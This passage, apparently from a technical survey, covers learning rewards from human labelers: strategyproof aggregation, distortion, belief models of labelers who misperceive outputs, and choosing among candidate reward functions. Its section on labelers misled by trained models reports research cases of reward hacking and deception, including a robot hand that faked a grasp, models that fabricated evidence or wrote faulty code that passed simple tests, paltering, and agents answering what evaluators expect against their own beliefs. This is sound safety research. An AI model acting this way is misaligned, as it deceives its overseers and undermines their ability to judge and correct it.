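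Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the overall impact of thousands of separate votes, exactly or as closely as the designer likes. Each labeler's welfare depends only on that impact, so every labeler does as well on average as under the separate votes, even though the model may decide individual queries differently.

A random dictatorship is a special case in which the designer draws a labeler at random for each query and follows their preference. If 60% of labelers prefer A to B, the model picks A 60% of the time. A labeler's vote counts only if they are drawn, and then it decides the outcome, so labelers have no reason to lie even if they don't know the odds of being drawn.

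Ordinary RLHF is close to a random dictatorship. At the optimum, the reward model reproduces the frequencies of the labels, averaged over queries. If queries have the same distribution in training and deployment, the deployed model then has the same impact as one that answers each query by drawing a labeler at random and copying their label. If labelers always choose the output they prefer and all queries have the same mix of labelers, ordinary training is a random dictatorship and therefore strategyproof. But if honest labelers sometimes choose the output they like less, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, they can gain by exaggerating. For example, a labeler who would honestly pick A 73% of the time does better by always picking it.

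This equivalence also assumes that the model follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities. In the training objective from the first section, that means setting $\lambda=1$ and using a reference model that assigns both outputs equal probability. With a smaller $\lambda$, the model almost always picks the output with the higher score, so the equivalence no longer holds.

Drawing a dictator is also harder when there are more than two outputs. Suppose half the labelers rank three outputs A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and a random dictator picks A or C. If half instead rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but the dictator picks B or C. A developer who has only pooled comparisons cannot tell these populations apart. Kim and colleagues point out that no method using only such data can therefore implement a random dictatorship.

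Their alternative limits what a group can gain, though individual labelers may still have a reason to lie. They work out which population shares are consistent with the comparisons and use these to choose a policy under which a group with share $w$ cannot push the probability of its favourite output above $\gamma_1 w+\gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1+\gamma_2=1$. If both constants are 0.5, a group with a 20% share can raise that probability to at most 60%.

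A random dictatorship can do much worse than the best option. Suppose 99 labelers each gain 1 if a program marks errors in colour instead of text, and one colour-blind labeler loses 120. Text is better overall, but the model picks colour 99% of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit. This doesn't contradict the $1/k$ guarantee, which requires that no reward be negative.

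They also calculated the loss on four sets of real choices. They fitted weights to each person's answers, assumed the model would face the same queries, and compared a random dictatorship with the policy that maximizes average welfare. In the Community Alignment data, 2,387 annotators chose between language model responses.

| Choices about | Average majority on a query | Accuracy of fitted weights on held-out choices | Welfare lost |
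|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 80% | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 76% | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 70.5% | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more. The 41.8% figure for the trolley problems is probably the least reliable, because the fitted weights predicted new choices worse, measured by log loss, than a constant guess of 50% would have. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be noise. A designer can avoid part of the loss by using simple majority voting on each query, which is also strategyproof and loses nothing when everyone feels equally strongly.

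For novel outputs, nobody has voted, so the designer has to trust the linear formula to predict how labelers would vote.

### What honest comparisons leave out

Strategyproof rules ignore how strongly labelers feel because strength is easy to exaggerate. Comparisons lose some information about strength of preference even when everyone is honest. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user picks an output worth $u$ over one worth $v$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u-v))$. A higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices.

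Suppose $\beta=5$ and 70 of 100 users prefer X to Y by 0.2, while the other 30 prefer Y by 0.6. Y is better on average, since its supporters gain 18 in total and X's supporters gain 14. But the larger group picks X 73% of the time and the smaller group picks Y 95% of the time, so X wins about 53% of comparisons. The smaller group's preference is three times as strong but moves its votes only about twice as far from an even split. If all 100 users preferred X by 0.02, X would win by about the same margin, but X would then be better on average. With one comparison per user, no amount of data distinguishes the two populations.

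Gölz and colleagues prove that any method that uses one comparison per user has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

in the worst case. This is 1.08 for $\beta=1$, 2.5 for $\beta=5$ and 5 for $\beta=10$. Ordinary RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when the model is free to move away from the reference model, and can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when it has to stay close. If developers choose the two outputs in a pair in a correlated way, there is no limit at all.

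Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lower bound. Its target is a distribution over outputs that no other permitted distribution beats in head-to-head comparisons. But it offers little protection against manipulation. When 51% of labelers prefer one of two outputs, both RLHF and NLHF can choose that output every time. Kim and colleagues show that neither method satisfies their limit on manipulation, no matter which constants one chooses.

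A developer can reduce distortion by giving different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy whose answers depend on the user's groups, and achieve the same bound within every group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF, so it received about 93% of its best achievable welfare instead of 78%. But if users can choose the settings that place them in a group, they can misreport those too.

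Strategic labelers would make distortion worse. In the example with X and Y, the comparisons contain information about the strength of preferences only because users with mild preferences sometimes pick the output they like less. If those users exaggerate by always picking their favourite, X wins 70% of comparisons and that information is lost.

### Do labelers misreport on purpose?

Most paid labelers have little reason to manipulate a model. A worker who supplies one label in a thousand has hardly any influence on the result, may never use the model, and usually doesn't know how the developer combines the labels. Wrong labels seem much more likely to come from carelessness or misunderstanding.

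*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but most people on a data-work platform probably don't understand it.

There is better evidence from other settings. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study by Perote and colleagues, in which people misreported more when their reports were combined by ordinary least squares than by a strategyproof method. Huang and colleagues also cite the clothing chain Zara, where store managers often inflated their shipment requests when popular items were scarce. The managers knew what their requests were for and had something to gain, which is less often true of people on a data-work platform.

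In the kidney data, people changed their answer 6.9% of the time when asked the same question again, according to Wojtowicz and colleagues. Someone exaggerating a preference would give the same answer every time, so these changes look more like ordinary noise from indecision or inattention.

Manipulation is a more realistic worry when a few people with a stake in the outcome supply the labels. The food donation data came from 19 stakeholders in a food rescue program who were choosing between possible recipients, so each had about 5% of the influence. A company that trains a coding model on its own programmers' feedback has a similar problem. So does any developer who trains on users' ratings, because an organized group can submit many of them.

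Correcting labelers' mistaken beliefs about a model could also make manipulation easier. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing labelers, between rounds of labeling, what the current model does, so that their beliefs about its abilities are accurate. It adds that this may show them how their preferences influence training, which a strategic labeler would want to know.

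A median does little harm when labelers are careless, because people who click at random split about equally between the two sides and rarely overturn a clear majority. It can do much more harm when labelers are mistaken. Program A from the earlier example deletes patients' records. Labelers who skim it prefer it to B by 1, and labelers who find the bug prefer B by 7. If 80% skim and 20% find the bug, the median preference is +1 for A, and A also wins about 58% of the votes in pooled comparisons. The mean preference is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 7 = −0.6, which correctly favours B. A median rule would treat the labelers who found the bug the same way as someone who pretends to care about blank lines.

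## Inferring values for outputs that labelers misperceive or have never seen

OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips came closer to the goal. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The people comparing the clips honestly reported what they saw, so neither better pay nor a strategyproof way of combining votes would have helped.

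Suppose the object is a ball and the robot's hand can grasp it, hover in front of it, or visibly miss it. The labeler wants the robot to grasp the ball, so a grasp is worth 1 and a miss is worth 0. The 0 is a convention, because comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. Hovering looks exactly like grasping on video, so it also earns 1.

| What the hand does | What the labeler believes | Label | Value if labels are taken at face value | Value given the labeler's belief |
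|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps | Grasps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hovers | Grasps | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| Misses | Misses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that takes the labels at face value rewards hovering as much as grasping. Hovering is easier, so training will probably produce a hand that hovers. If the learner is also given the labeler's belief that the hand had the ball both times, it treats both labels as evidence about grasping and gives grasping a value of 1. It then has no evidence about hovering, which could be worth 0, −5 or even 3.

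A second camera at the side lets the labeler see the gap between the hand and the ball, so the labeler gives hovering a 0. In practice, OpenAI used a simpler fix, adding thick white lines to the scene to make it easy for people to judge depth.

### Working back from what labelers believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. They describe each output $y$ by its features. Let $\lambda_f(y)$ be how strongly feature $f$ is present in $y$, $\epsilon_f(y)$ how strongly the labeler believes it is present, and $v_f$ what the feature is worth to the labeler. Then

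$$\text{true value of } y = \sum_f \lambda_f(y)\,v_f, \qquad \text{value expressed in the labels} = \sum_f \epsilon_f(y)\,v_f$$

A belief model is an explicit account of what a labeler believes an output contains when judging it. Here it consists of the features, $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$. The developer looks for feature values that fit the labels under the second formula, then puts them into the first to get the outputs' true values.

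Often several sets of feature values fit the labels. A change $d$ to the feature values doesn't affect the fit if $\sum_f \epsilon_f(y)\,d_f = 0$ for every labeled output. The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the outputs' true values, $\sum_f \lambda_f(y)\,d_f$, that such changes to the feature values can cause. With one camera, the developer can change the value of hovering by any amount without affecting the fit, so its value is completely ambiguous.

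The ambiguity disappears exactly when every undetectable change also leaves all the true values unchanged. Equivalently, the true feature list of every output can be built by adding and subtracting the feature lists that labelers believed they saw. No one needs to have judged the output correctly.

The clinic's labelers gave program A a 5 because they thought it was tidy and merged records correctly, not knowing that it deleted patients. They gave the clumsier program B a 4. Suppose they also gave a −4 to a third program, C, which is as clumsy as B and deleted a patient from the sample while they watched. Subtracting B's features from those the labelers imagined A had leaves only A's extra tidiness. Adding C's features brings in the deletion and gives A's true features, so A's true value is 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. A labeler who knew about the deletions would have given A that score, although every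 labeler in this example gave it a 5. Lang and Forré work through a similar case in which a labeler fails to detect a security vulnerability.

The developer has to know that A deletes patients, and for a single program it would be better to tell the labelers. A belief model becomes useful when the labels already exist or there are a million programs, and an automatic check can find the deletions with less work than people would need to relabel everything. The calculation also assumes that a deletion is equally bad in tidy and clumsy programs.

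The same formulas cover outputs that nobody has labeled. Suppose a group of agents that keeps the clinic's databases in sync is tidy and merges correctly, but runs unattended for months. Its value is 5 plus the value of running unattended. If no labeler has ever believed that an output had this feature, $\epsilon$ is zero for the feature in all the data, and the labels fit equally well whether running unattended is worth +10 or −10. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had already found that accounting for what labelers cannot see sometimes determines the values up to an additive constant, but in other realistic cases leaves an ambiguity that more feedback of the same kind cannot remove.

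Even when there is no ambiguity in theory, small errors in the labels can cause larger errors in the inferred values. Suppose the second camera is blurry, so that a real grasp leaves the labeler 90% sure they saw a grasp, and hovering leaves them 60% sure they saw one. Hovering is the only alternative they consider. If grasping is worth 1 and hovering 0, the labels are 0.9 and 0.6, and a developer who knows those percentages can solve two equations to recover the right values. If noise adds 0.05 to the label for hovering, the inferred value of hovering rises by 0.15. With a blurrier camera, on which hovering leaves the labeler 85% sure, the same noise raises it by 0.9, almost the full value of a grasp.

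### Covering the labeler without matching them

Nobody can write down exactly how a labeler divides a four-thousand-line program into features. Lang and Forré therefore require only that their belief model cover the labeler. This means that for any values the labeler might hold, some setting of the model's own feature values must reproduce both the labeler's judgements and the true values of the outputs.

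If a covering model also leaves no ambiguity, fitting it to the labels recovers the true values. By the definition of covering, at least one setting of the model fits the labels and gives the true values. With no ambiguity, every setting that fits the labels gives the same values, so the developer can use any of them.

The model's features may differ completely from the labeler's. A labeler may think of tidiness as one thing, while the model counts comments, blank lines and long function names. The model still works if some weighted sum of the counts gives both the program's actual tidiness and the tidiness the labeler believes it has. The model may also contain features the labeler has never considered. Adding features makes it easier to cover the labeler, but may also create ambiguity, because the same labels now have to determine more values.

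Lang and Forré propose building such models from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. A foundation model's internal activations encode many features, and sums of these features may be rich enough to represent the ones people care about. In outline, the developer would obtain two representations of each output, one of what it contains and one of what the labeler believes it contains. For program A, the first might come from a model given all the code, and the second from a model given only the summary, a few files and the sample run. The developer would fit a reward to the labels using the second representation, then apply that reward to the first.

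The second reading must reproduce the labeler's mistakes. If the foundation model guesses from the summary that A mishandles patients with the same name, it is a poor stand-in for a labeler who noticed nothing. A more capable model may need more help to imitate someone who overlooks things. The first reading must describe correctly what the program does. If the model also misses the deletions, the two readings match and A still gets the higher reward.

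This part of the paper is a proposal without an experiment, and nobody seems to have trained a model on a reward built this way since. In related later work, *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) found that language models predicted a particular person's beliefs better when told about that person's demographics or earlier stances. Giving them both usually worked best, though the benefit of each varied a lot between subjects. Predicting someone's opinions is probably easier than predicting which bug they will miss in fifteen minutes.

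*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyzes how mistaken beliefs carry over into a learned reward. The beliefs are the learner's estimates of a hidden state, not the labeler's, but the structure of the error is still instructive. The error bound has one term that shrinks as people supply more comparisons and another, from errors in the learner's model of the world, that does not. It also includes a less important bias from the regularization that keeps the calculation stable.

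In a long task, errors in belief can accumulate. Zolnouri and Cayci's guarantee requires

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

where $\kappa_P$ measures how quickly the hidden state forgets its past, and $\kappa_\Phi$ how similar the observations look in different states. If $\kappa_P=0.8$ and $\kappa_\Phi=0.5$, then $\alpha=0.5$, and the bound on the expected belief error never exceeds twice the error from one step. If $\kappa_P$ is only 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1.25 and the guarantee disappears. A deleted patient record usually stays deleted, so a system that can delete records has a $\kappa_P$ close to zero and fails the condition unless the observations reveal almost nothing. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that errors will explode. But the agents that run for months are a case the theorem doesn't cover.

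### Why labels alone are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a developer can't skip belief models and let the data determine both what labelers want and where they go wrong. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. A labeler's planner includes everything that turns their values into clicks: what they notice, what they believe and how they choose. The developer observes only the behaviour $p(R)$.

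Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A labeler who always picks tidy programs may like tidiness and choose what they like, hate tidiness and choose what they hate, or have no preferences and just happen to click that way. All three explanations predict the same clicks on every future pair, so even unlimited data of this kind can't separate them. They add that without assumptions about the planner, any policy may have at least half the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what a policy yields and what the best policy would have yielded.

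People usually resolve such puzzles by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Once the program contains the labeler's behaviour, it takes hardly any more code to add that they have no preferences, or that they like whatever they choose. The sensible explanation, that the labeler values correct merging but skims and trusts tidy code, needs a longer program because it has to describe real human biases. Its opposite is about as simple, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs.

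The simplicity result, unlike the first theorem, depends on the programming language used to measure length. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann call their statements semi-formal for this reason, and argue only that they hold in any reasonable language.

They conclude that a developer has to add "normative assumptions" that they can't get from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Ordinary RLHF relies on them too, since fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to labels assumes that labelers see what an output does and tend to choose what they prefer. Taking labels at face value is therefore a belief model, and it was a poor model of the labelers in the robot hand example.

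Payments can support part of the assumption. A labeler who wants money and understands the payment rule has a reason not to report the reverse of what they think, which makes planners that produce such reports less plausible. But payments can't rule out planners that contain mistaken beliefs.

### What a wrong belief model costs

Developers have to assume something about labelers, so it matters how much damage a wrong assumption does. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a robot that learns from a person's shopping. The person couldn't evaluate the cheaper package, so they bought the flashy one. A robot that doesn't know this infers that the person values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot can learn the opposite of what someone wants, because their feedback is the worst under the true reward of all the options the robot thinks they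 had. Some mistakes about what the person could have chosen do less harm than others, so a developer who can't avoid mistakes can lean towards the safer ones.

A developer's wrong assumption about a labeler's irrationality may do more harm than the irrationality itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given a simulated person's bias with learners that always assumed noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often. In randomly generated tasks and a driving simulation, assuming the wrong kind of person harmed reward inference much more than differences between the biases did. One simulated person was short-sighted and chose a nearby reward without noticing a better one farther away. The learner that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one.

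In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give one discouraging result and one more encouraging result about how accurate the model of the person must be. The discouraging result is a theorem about tasks with continuous actions. However small the permitted error in the model, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that error, yet whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible squared distance. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the dataset, which real people are unlikely to do.

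The better answer requires the probability of the observed behaviour to fall off smoothly as the assumed reward moves away from its best fit. Let $c$ be the minimum rate at which it curves downward (on a logarithmic scale). Then, averaged over datasets,

$$\text{squared error in the reward} \ \le\ \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the human model}$$

where the model's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. Suppose a labeler picks A 73% of the time and the model predicts 70% for someone with those values. The divergence is about 0.002. If $c=0.2$, the inferred gap between A and B is off by at most about 0.15. If $c=0.002$, it could be off by 1.5, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

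Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases in grid worlds and in the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, and also used demonstrations from real people. When their smoothness condition was likely to hold, small errors in the model of people did not cause large errors in the reward. They conclude that improving these models is worthwhile.

The condition fails when labelers misperceive outputs. With one camera, the labels are equally probable whatever hovering is worth, so $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite. With a blurry second camera, $c$ is positive but small. Hong and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that the data determine the reward uniquely. Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the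 reward passes a given threshold, and conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors. Both papers study inference from people's actions rather than comparisons, but the developer faces the same problem of inferring values from behaviour.

Learning the model of the person from data would avoid having to guess it. Hong and colleagues mention that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn general biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, but that this proved difficult without prior knowledge. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly reports significant practical challenges in learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps. These difficulties are unsurprising given Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

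### Two belief models that fit the same labels

A belief model can fit every label, leave no ambiguity and still be wrong. Suppose the clinic's labelers have watched tests of some programs, and rate a correct merge 5 points above a failed one. When they haven't seen a program tested, they rate it 2 points higher if it keeps a detailed log. Two developers disagree about why the log adds 2 points.

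The first developer thinks labelers trust logs, putting the chance of a correct merge at 50% without a log and 90% with one. The extra 40 percentage points of confidence are worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the log itself is worth nothing. The second developer thinks labelers put the chance at 50% either way and value having a log to consult at 2.

Now the clinic considers two groups of agents that would run for months. Group X keeps detailed logs and merges correctly 80% of the time. Group Y keeps no logs and always merges correctly. The groups are otherwise alike.

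| | Value of X | Value of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers trust logs | 0.8 × 5 + 0 = 4 | 5 | Y |
| Labelers like logs | 0.8 × 5 + 2 = 6 | 5 | X |

Each developer has determined all the values uniquely and would see no reason to worry. More labels of the same kind would make both more certain.

A covering model broad enough to include both kinds of labeler must allow both explanations of the same labels, and therefore both sets of values for X and Y, so it can't avoid the ambiguity. Bergemann and Morris's larger type spaces involve a similar tradeoff, because a designer who rules out fewer possibilities can guarantee less. Choosing what to train towards when several reward functions remain possible is a separate decision.

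In this example, the developer could ask labelers how likely they think a program is to merge correctly, once with the log and once without it. Unlike most labeling questions, this one has an answer that the developer can check by running the program on test records. The developer can then score each labeler's forecast against the result, without relying on other labelers' answers. This works for short programs because a test takes minutes, but for the groups of agents, the result would arrive months after the labels.

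### Labelers misled by trained models

So far we have treated the labelers' mistakes as unchanging, as if the hand just happened to hover where the camera couldn't see the gap. Training makes these mistakes worse, because it rewards the model for finding ways to look good. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on feedback from labelers who see only part of what happens must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the model makes its performance look better than it is, for instance by hiding a program's error messages. In overjustification, the model gives up some real performance to make a good impression, for instance by slowing the program down with unnecessary progress reports.

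In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, then compared their decisions with known answers. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems. The models had learned to choose or invent evidence for their answers about the passages, and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests and were harder to read.

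A belief model that was right before training can therefore be badly wrong afterwards. Suppose labelers approve 90% of sound programs and 50% of faulty ones. If they approve 70% of a model's programs, half are sound. If training raises the approval of faulty programs by 18 points, to 68%, the same 70% overall rate means only about one program in eleven is sound. A developer still using the old error rates would estimate that half are sound.

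*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured satisfaction and four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating of 5, an increase of 48% on the baseline. On a benchmark in which assistants advise people in a marketplace, all four kinds became substantially more common. On questions testing political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2% and paltering by 4.1%. These increases make the top ratings look much less reassuring, although, unlike Wen and colleagues' experiment, they don't measure how often a false claim fooled an evaluator.

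*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) offers evidence about which cues a belief model should include. It asked people to evaluate several language models over three rounds, with increasingly detailed assessment forms, and studied their reasoning as well as their scores. The evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. All three are easy to measure automatically, so a developer could include them as cues that raise a labeler's belief that an answer is right. But some people may like formal answers for their own sake, and the developer would then face the same problem as with the logs.

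### Changing what the labeler sees

The white lines in OpenAI's robot experiment made a belief model unnecessary, at least for that mistake. Developers have tried to do the same for text and code by having another model point out problems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when given model-written critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticize code. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated flawless. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

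Debate adds a second model to argue the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models that could see a passage argue for different answers before a judge who could not see it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Because these judges were only missing the text, the experiment doesn't show whether debate helps a judge who has all the code but can't understand it.

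Either method could work well for program A. A critic only has to produce two patients with the same name and date of birth. In about a minute, the labeler can add them to the sample, run the program and see one disappear. The labeler doesn't have to trust the critic, because checking the flaw is much easier than finding it. But if the critic says that a group of agents will start mixing up records in its fourth month, the labeler can't check this quickly, so the label depends on whom they believe.

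*RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see simulated consequences of an output before they judge it. A labeler who watched a simulated year of the clinic's records would be better placed to judge a proposal than one who only read it. But the simulation will omit the patients with matching names if its builder didn't think of them.

Asking the trained model what it knows takes even less work, but training may have made its answers unreliable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that answers questions and does best when its answer matches the evaluator's. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if its answers to some question differ from the truth in a way the agent can learn from training. If so, a sufficiently capable agent learns to give the evaluator's answer, even when it believes something else. If the clinic's evaluators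 always think that tidy programs are safe, we should expect a model trained to satisfy them to answer "yes" when asked whether program A is safe, even if it has found the deletions.

The theorem doesn't apply if the evaluator is right about everything the developer might ask. Critiques and debate are meant to bring evaluators closer to that accuracy by correcting their mistakes before a model can learn them. But a critic trained on the same labelers' approval has the same incentive as the model it criticizes. It should do better if the developer rewards it for finding bugs that a test confirms.

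These aids also change the belief model a developer needs. A labeler who has read a critique may notice the deletion, or may believe in a bug the critic invented, and neither belief appears in data from labelers who worked alone. As an affordable compromise, the developer could have experts investigate a random sample of outputs for several days, then use their findings to estimate which features ordinary labelers miss. The developer would have to repeat this as training changes the outputs, since labelers' error rates on an earlier model's outputs may no longer apply.

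For agents that run for months, labelers may have no settled view to infer, and watching the agents work could lead them to form one view or several in succession. The developer would then have to decide which of those views the reward should represent.

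## Choosing what to train towards when several reward functions remain possible

Suppose the clinic's developer has tried every plausible belief model, and three reward functions still fit the labels. They rate ordinary programs alike but differ on software that acts on its own. Labelers would welcome it under reward 1, put up with some of it under reward 2, and dislike it under reward 3. The developer can train towards one of three policies. Policy A writes a program that a person runs by hand, policy B sets up agents that ask before they change a record, and policy C sets up agents that run unattended.

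| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Expected value | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | **4** | 8 | 0.33 |
| Policy B | 9 | 5 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 | **3** | **0.75** |
| Policy C | 12 | 2 | 0 | **7.6** | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The expected values are calculated with a probability of 0.6 for reward 1 and 0.2 for each of the other two, so policy C's expected value is 0.6 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.6. A policy's worst-case value is the smallest number in its row.

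Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward function. The best values are 12, 5 and 4, so policy A's regrets are 8, 1 and 0, policy B's are 3, 0 and 1, and policy C's are 0, 3 and 4. The competitive ratio uses fractions instead of differences. Policy B achieves 9/12, 5/5 and 3/4 of the best values, so it gets at least 75% of the best value under each reward function.

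A designer can also set a floor and maximize expected value among the policies that never fall below it. A floor of 3 rules out policy C, and B then has a higher expected value than A (7.0 against 4.0). A designer would therefore choose C by expected value, A by worst-case value, and B by regret, the competitive ratio or the floor.

### What speaks for each criterion

Expected value is the natural choice for a developer who trusts the probabilities. Policy C yields 3 more than B under reward 1 and 3 less under each of the others, so C has the higher expected value exactly when reward 1 is more than 50% likely. The developer can't tell from the labels whether it is, because all three rewards fit them, so the 0.6 probability is the developer's own opinion.

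Choosing the policy with the best worst-case value requires no probabilities, and it makes sense when a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting patient records. In this table, that rule picks policy A, which scores only 1 more than B under reward 3 but 5 less under reward 1 and 1 less under reward 2. Even if a developer had ruled out reward 1, A would have the higher expected value only if they thought reward 3 was more than 50% likely.

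Worst-case value also depends on where each reward has its zero, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 6 to every value under reward 3 leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, but the column changes from 4, 3, 0 to 10, 9, 6. The worst-case values become 4, 5 and 2, and the choice switches from A to B. Competitive ratios and floors have the same problem. Regret avoids it because the added constant cancels, and for the same reason the constant can't change which policy has the highest expected value. A developer using worst-case value therefore has to fix a common zero, for instance by scoring the reference model's average output as 0 under every reward. This assumes the reference model is equally good whichever reward is true, which may be wrong.

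Regret has a different weakness, in that it depends on the list of alternatives. Suppose we add a reckless fourth policy worth 15, −5 and −5. Its worst-case regret is 10, so minimizing regret would never select it. But it raises the best value under reward 1 to 15, which raises B's worst-case regret to 6 while C's stays at 4, so the choice moves from B to C. A language model can produce an enormous number of outputs, so the list is never really complete.

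Options sometimes tie on worst-case regret. In the earlier example about logs, group X was worth 4 or 6, depending on why labelers liked logs, and group Y was worth 5 either way. Both have a worst-case regret of 1, but Y has the higher worst-case value, 5 rather than 4.

A designer can often lower worst-case regret by randomizing. Choosing B two-thirds of the time and C one-third yields 10, 4 and 2 on average under the three rewards, which lowers the worst-case regret from 3 to 2. These averages apply only across many clinics, because any one clinic gets either agents that ask or agents that don't.

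### Paying a share of the output

Economists have studied a problem that resembles reward hacking. A principal hires an agent and knows only some of the actions the agent can take. The principal sees the output but not how the agent produced it. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, looked for the contract with the best worst case for the principal, whatever the unknown actions are. Under very general conditions, this contract pays the agent a fixed share of the output.

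Suppose the only known action produces output worth 100 and costs the agent 4. With a 20% share, the agent earns 20 − 4 = 16 after costs, and will switch only to an action that earns at least as much. Since no action has a negative cost, the agent's pay under any new action must average at least 16. Average output must therefore be at least 80, and the principal's remaining 80% at least 64. The principal can work this out without knowing anything about the new action. A share of 10% would guarantee the principal only 54, and a share of 30% about 61.

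A bonus gives much less protection. Suppose the contract pays a flat 20 once output reaches 50, and the agent finds a way to produce exactly 50 at no cost. The agent's profit rises from 16 to 20, while the principal's falls from 80 to 30.

*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that a principal can do better still by drawing the share at random, and that the gain can be arbitrarily large.

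A model in training resembles the agent in Carroll's argument because it finds outputs that nobody foresaw, like the robot hand that hovered in front of the ball. Part of the argument carries over. If training succeeds, the model's score minus the penalty is at least as high as the reference model's score, whatever outputs it has found. But the agent's earnings protect the principal only because both receive fixed fractions of the same observed output. A developer trains the model on reward-model scores but cares about something else. Hovering earned the full score, and giving the model a different share of that score would not have changed this. A share of 0.2, for example, multiplies every score by 0.2, which has the same effect on training as making the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ five times as large.

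The argument is more useful when a developer can measure what matters. If a test can count correctly merged records, a reward proportional to the count is safer than a bonus for getting 95% of them right. A model can earn that bonus while ignoring the hardest 5%, which would probably include records of patients who share a name and date of birth.

Share rules also do well by the competitive ratio. *Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) considers a buyer who knows what each quantity is worth but nothing about the supplier's costs. Comparing rules by their worst-case value doesn't help this buyer, because costs might be so high that every rule earns almost nothing. The goal is instead to find the rule that guarantees the largest fraction of the surplus a fully informed buyer could have obtained.

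Let a quantity $q$ be worth $q^\sigma/\sigma$ to the buyer, with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. If each unit costs the supplier the same amount, the best rule pays the supplier a share $\sigma$ of what the quantity is worth to the buyer. The guaranteed fraction is

$$\sigma^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

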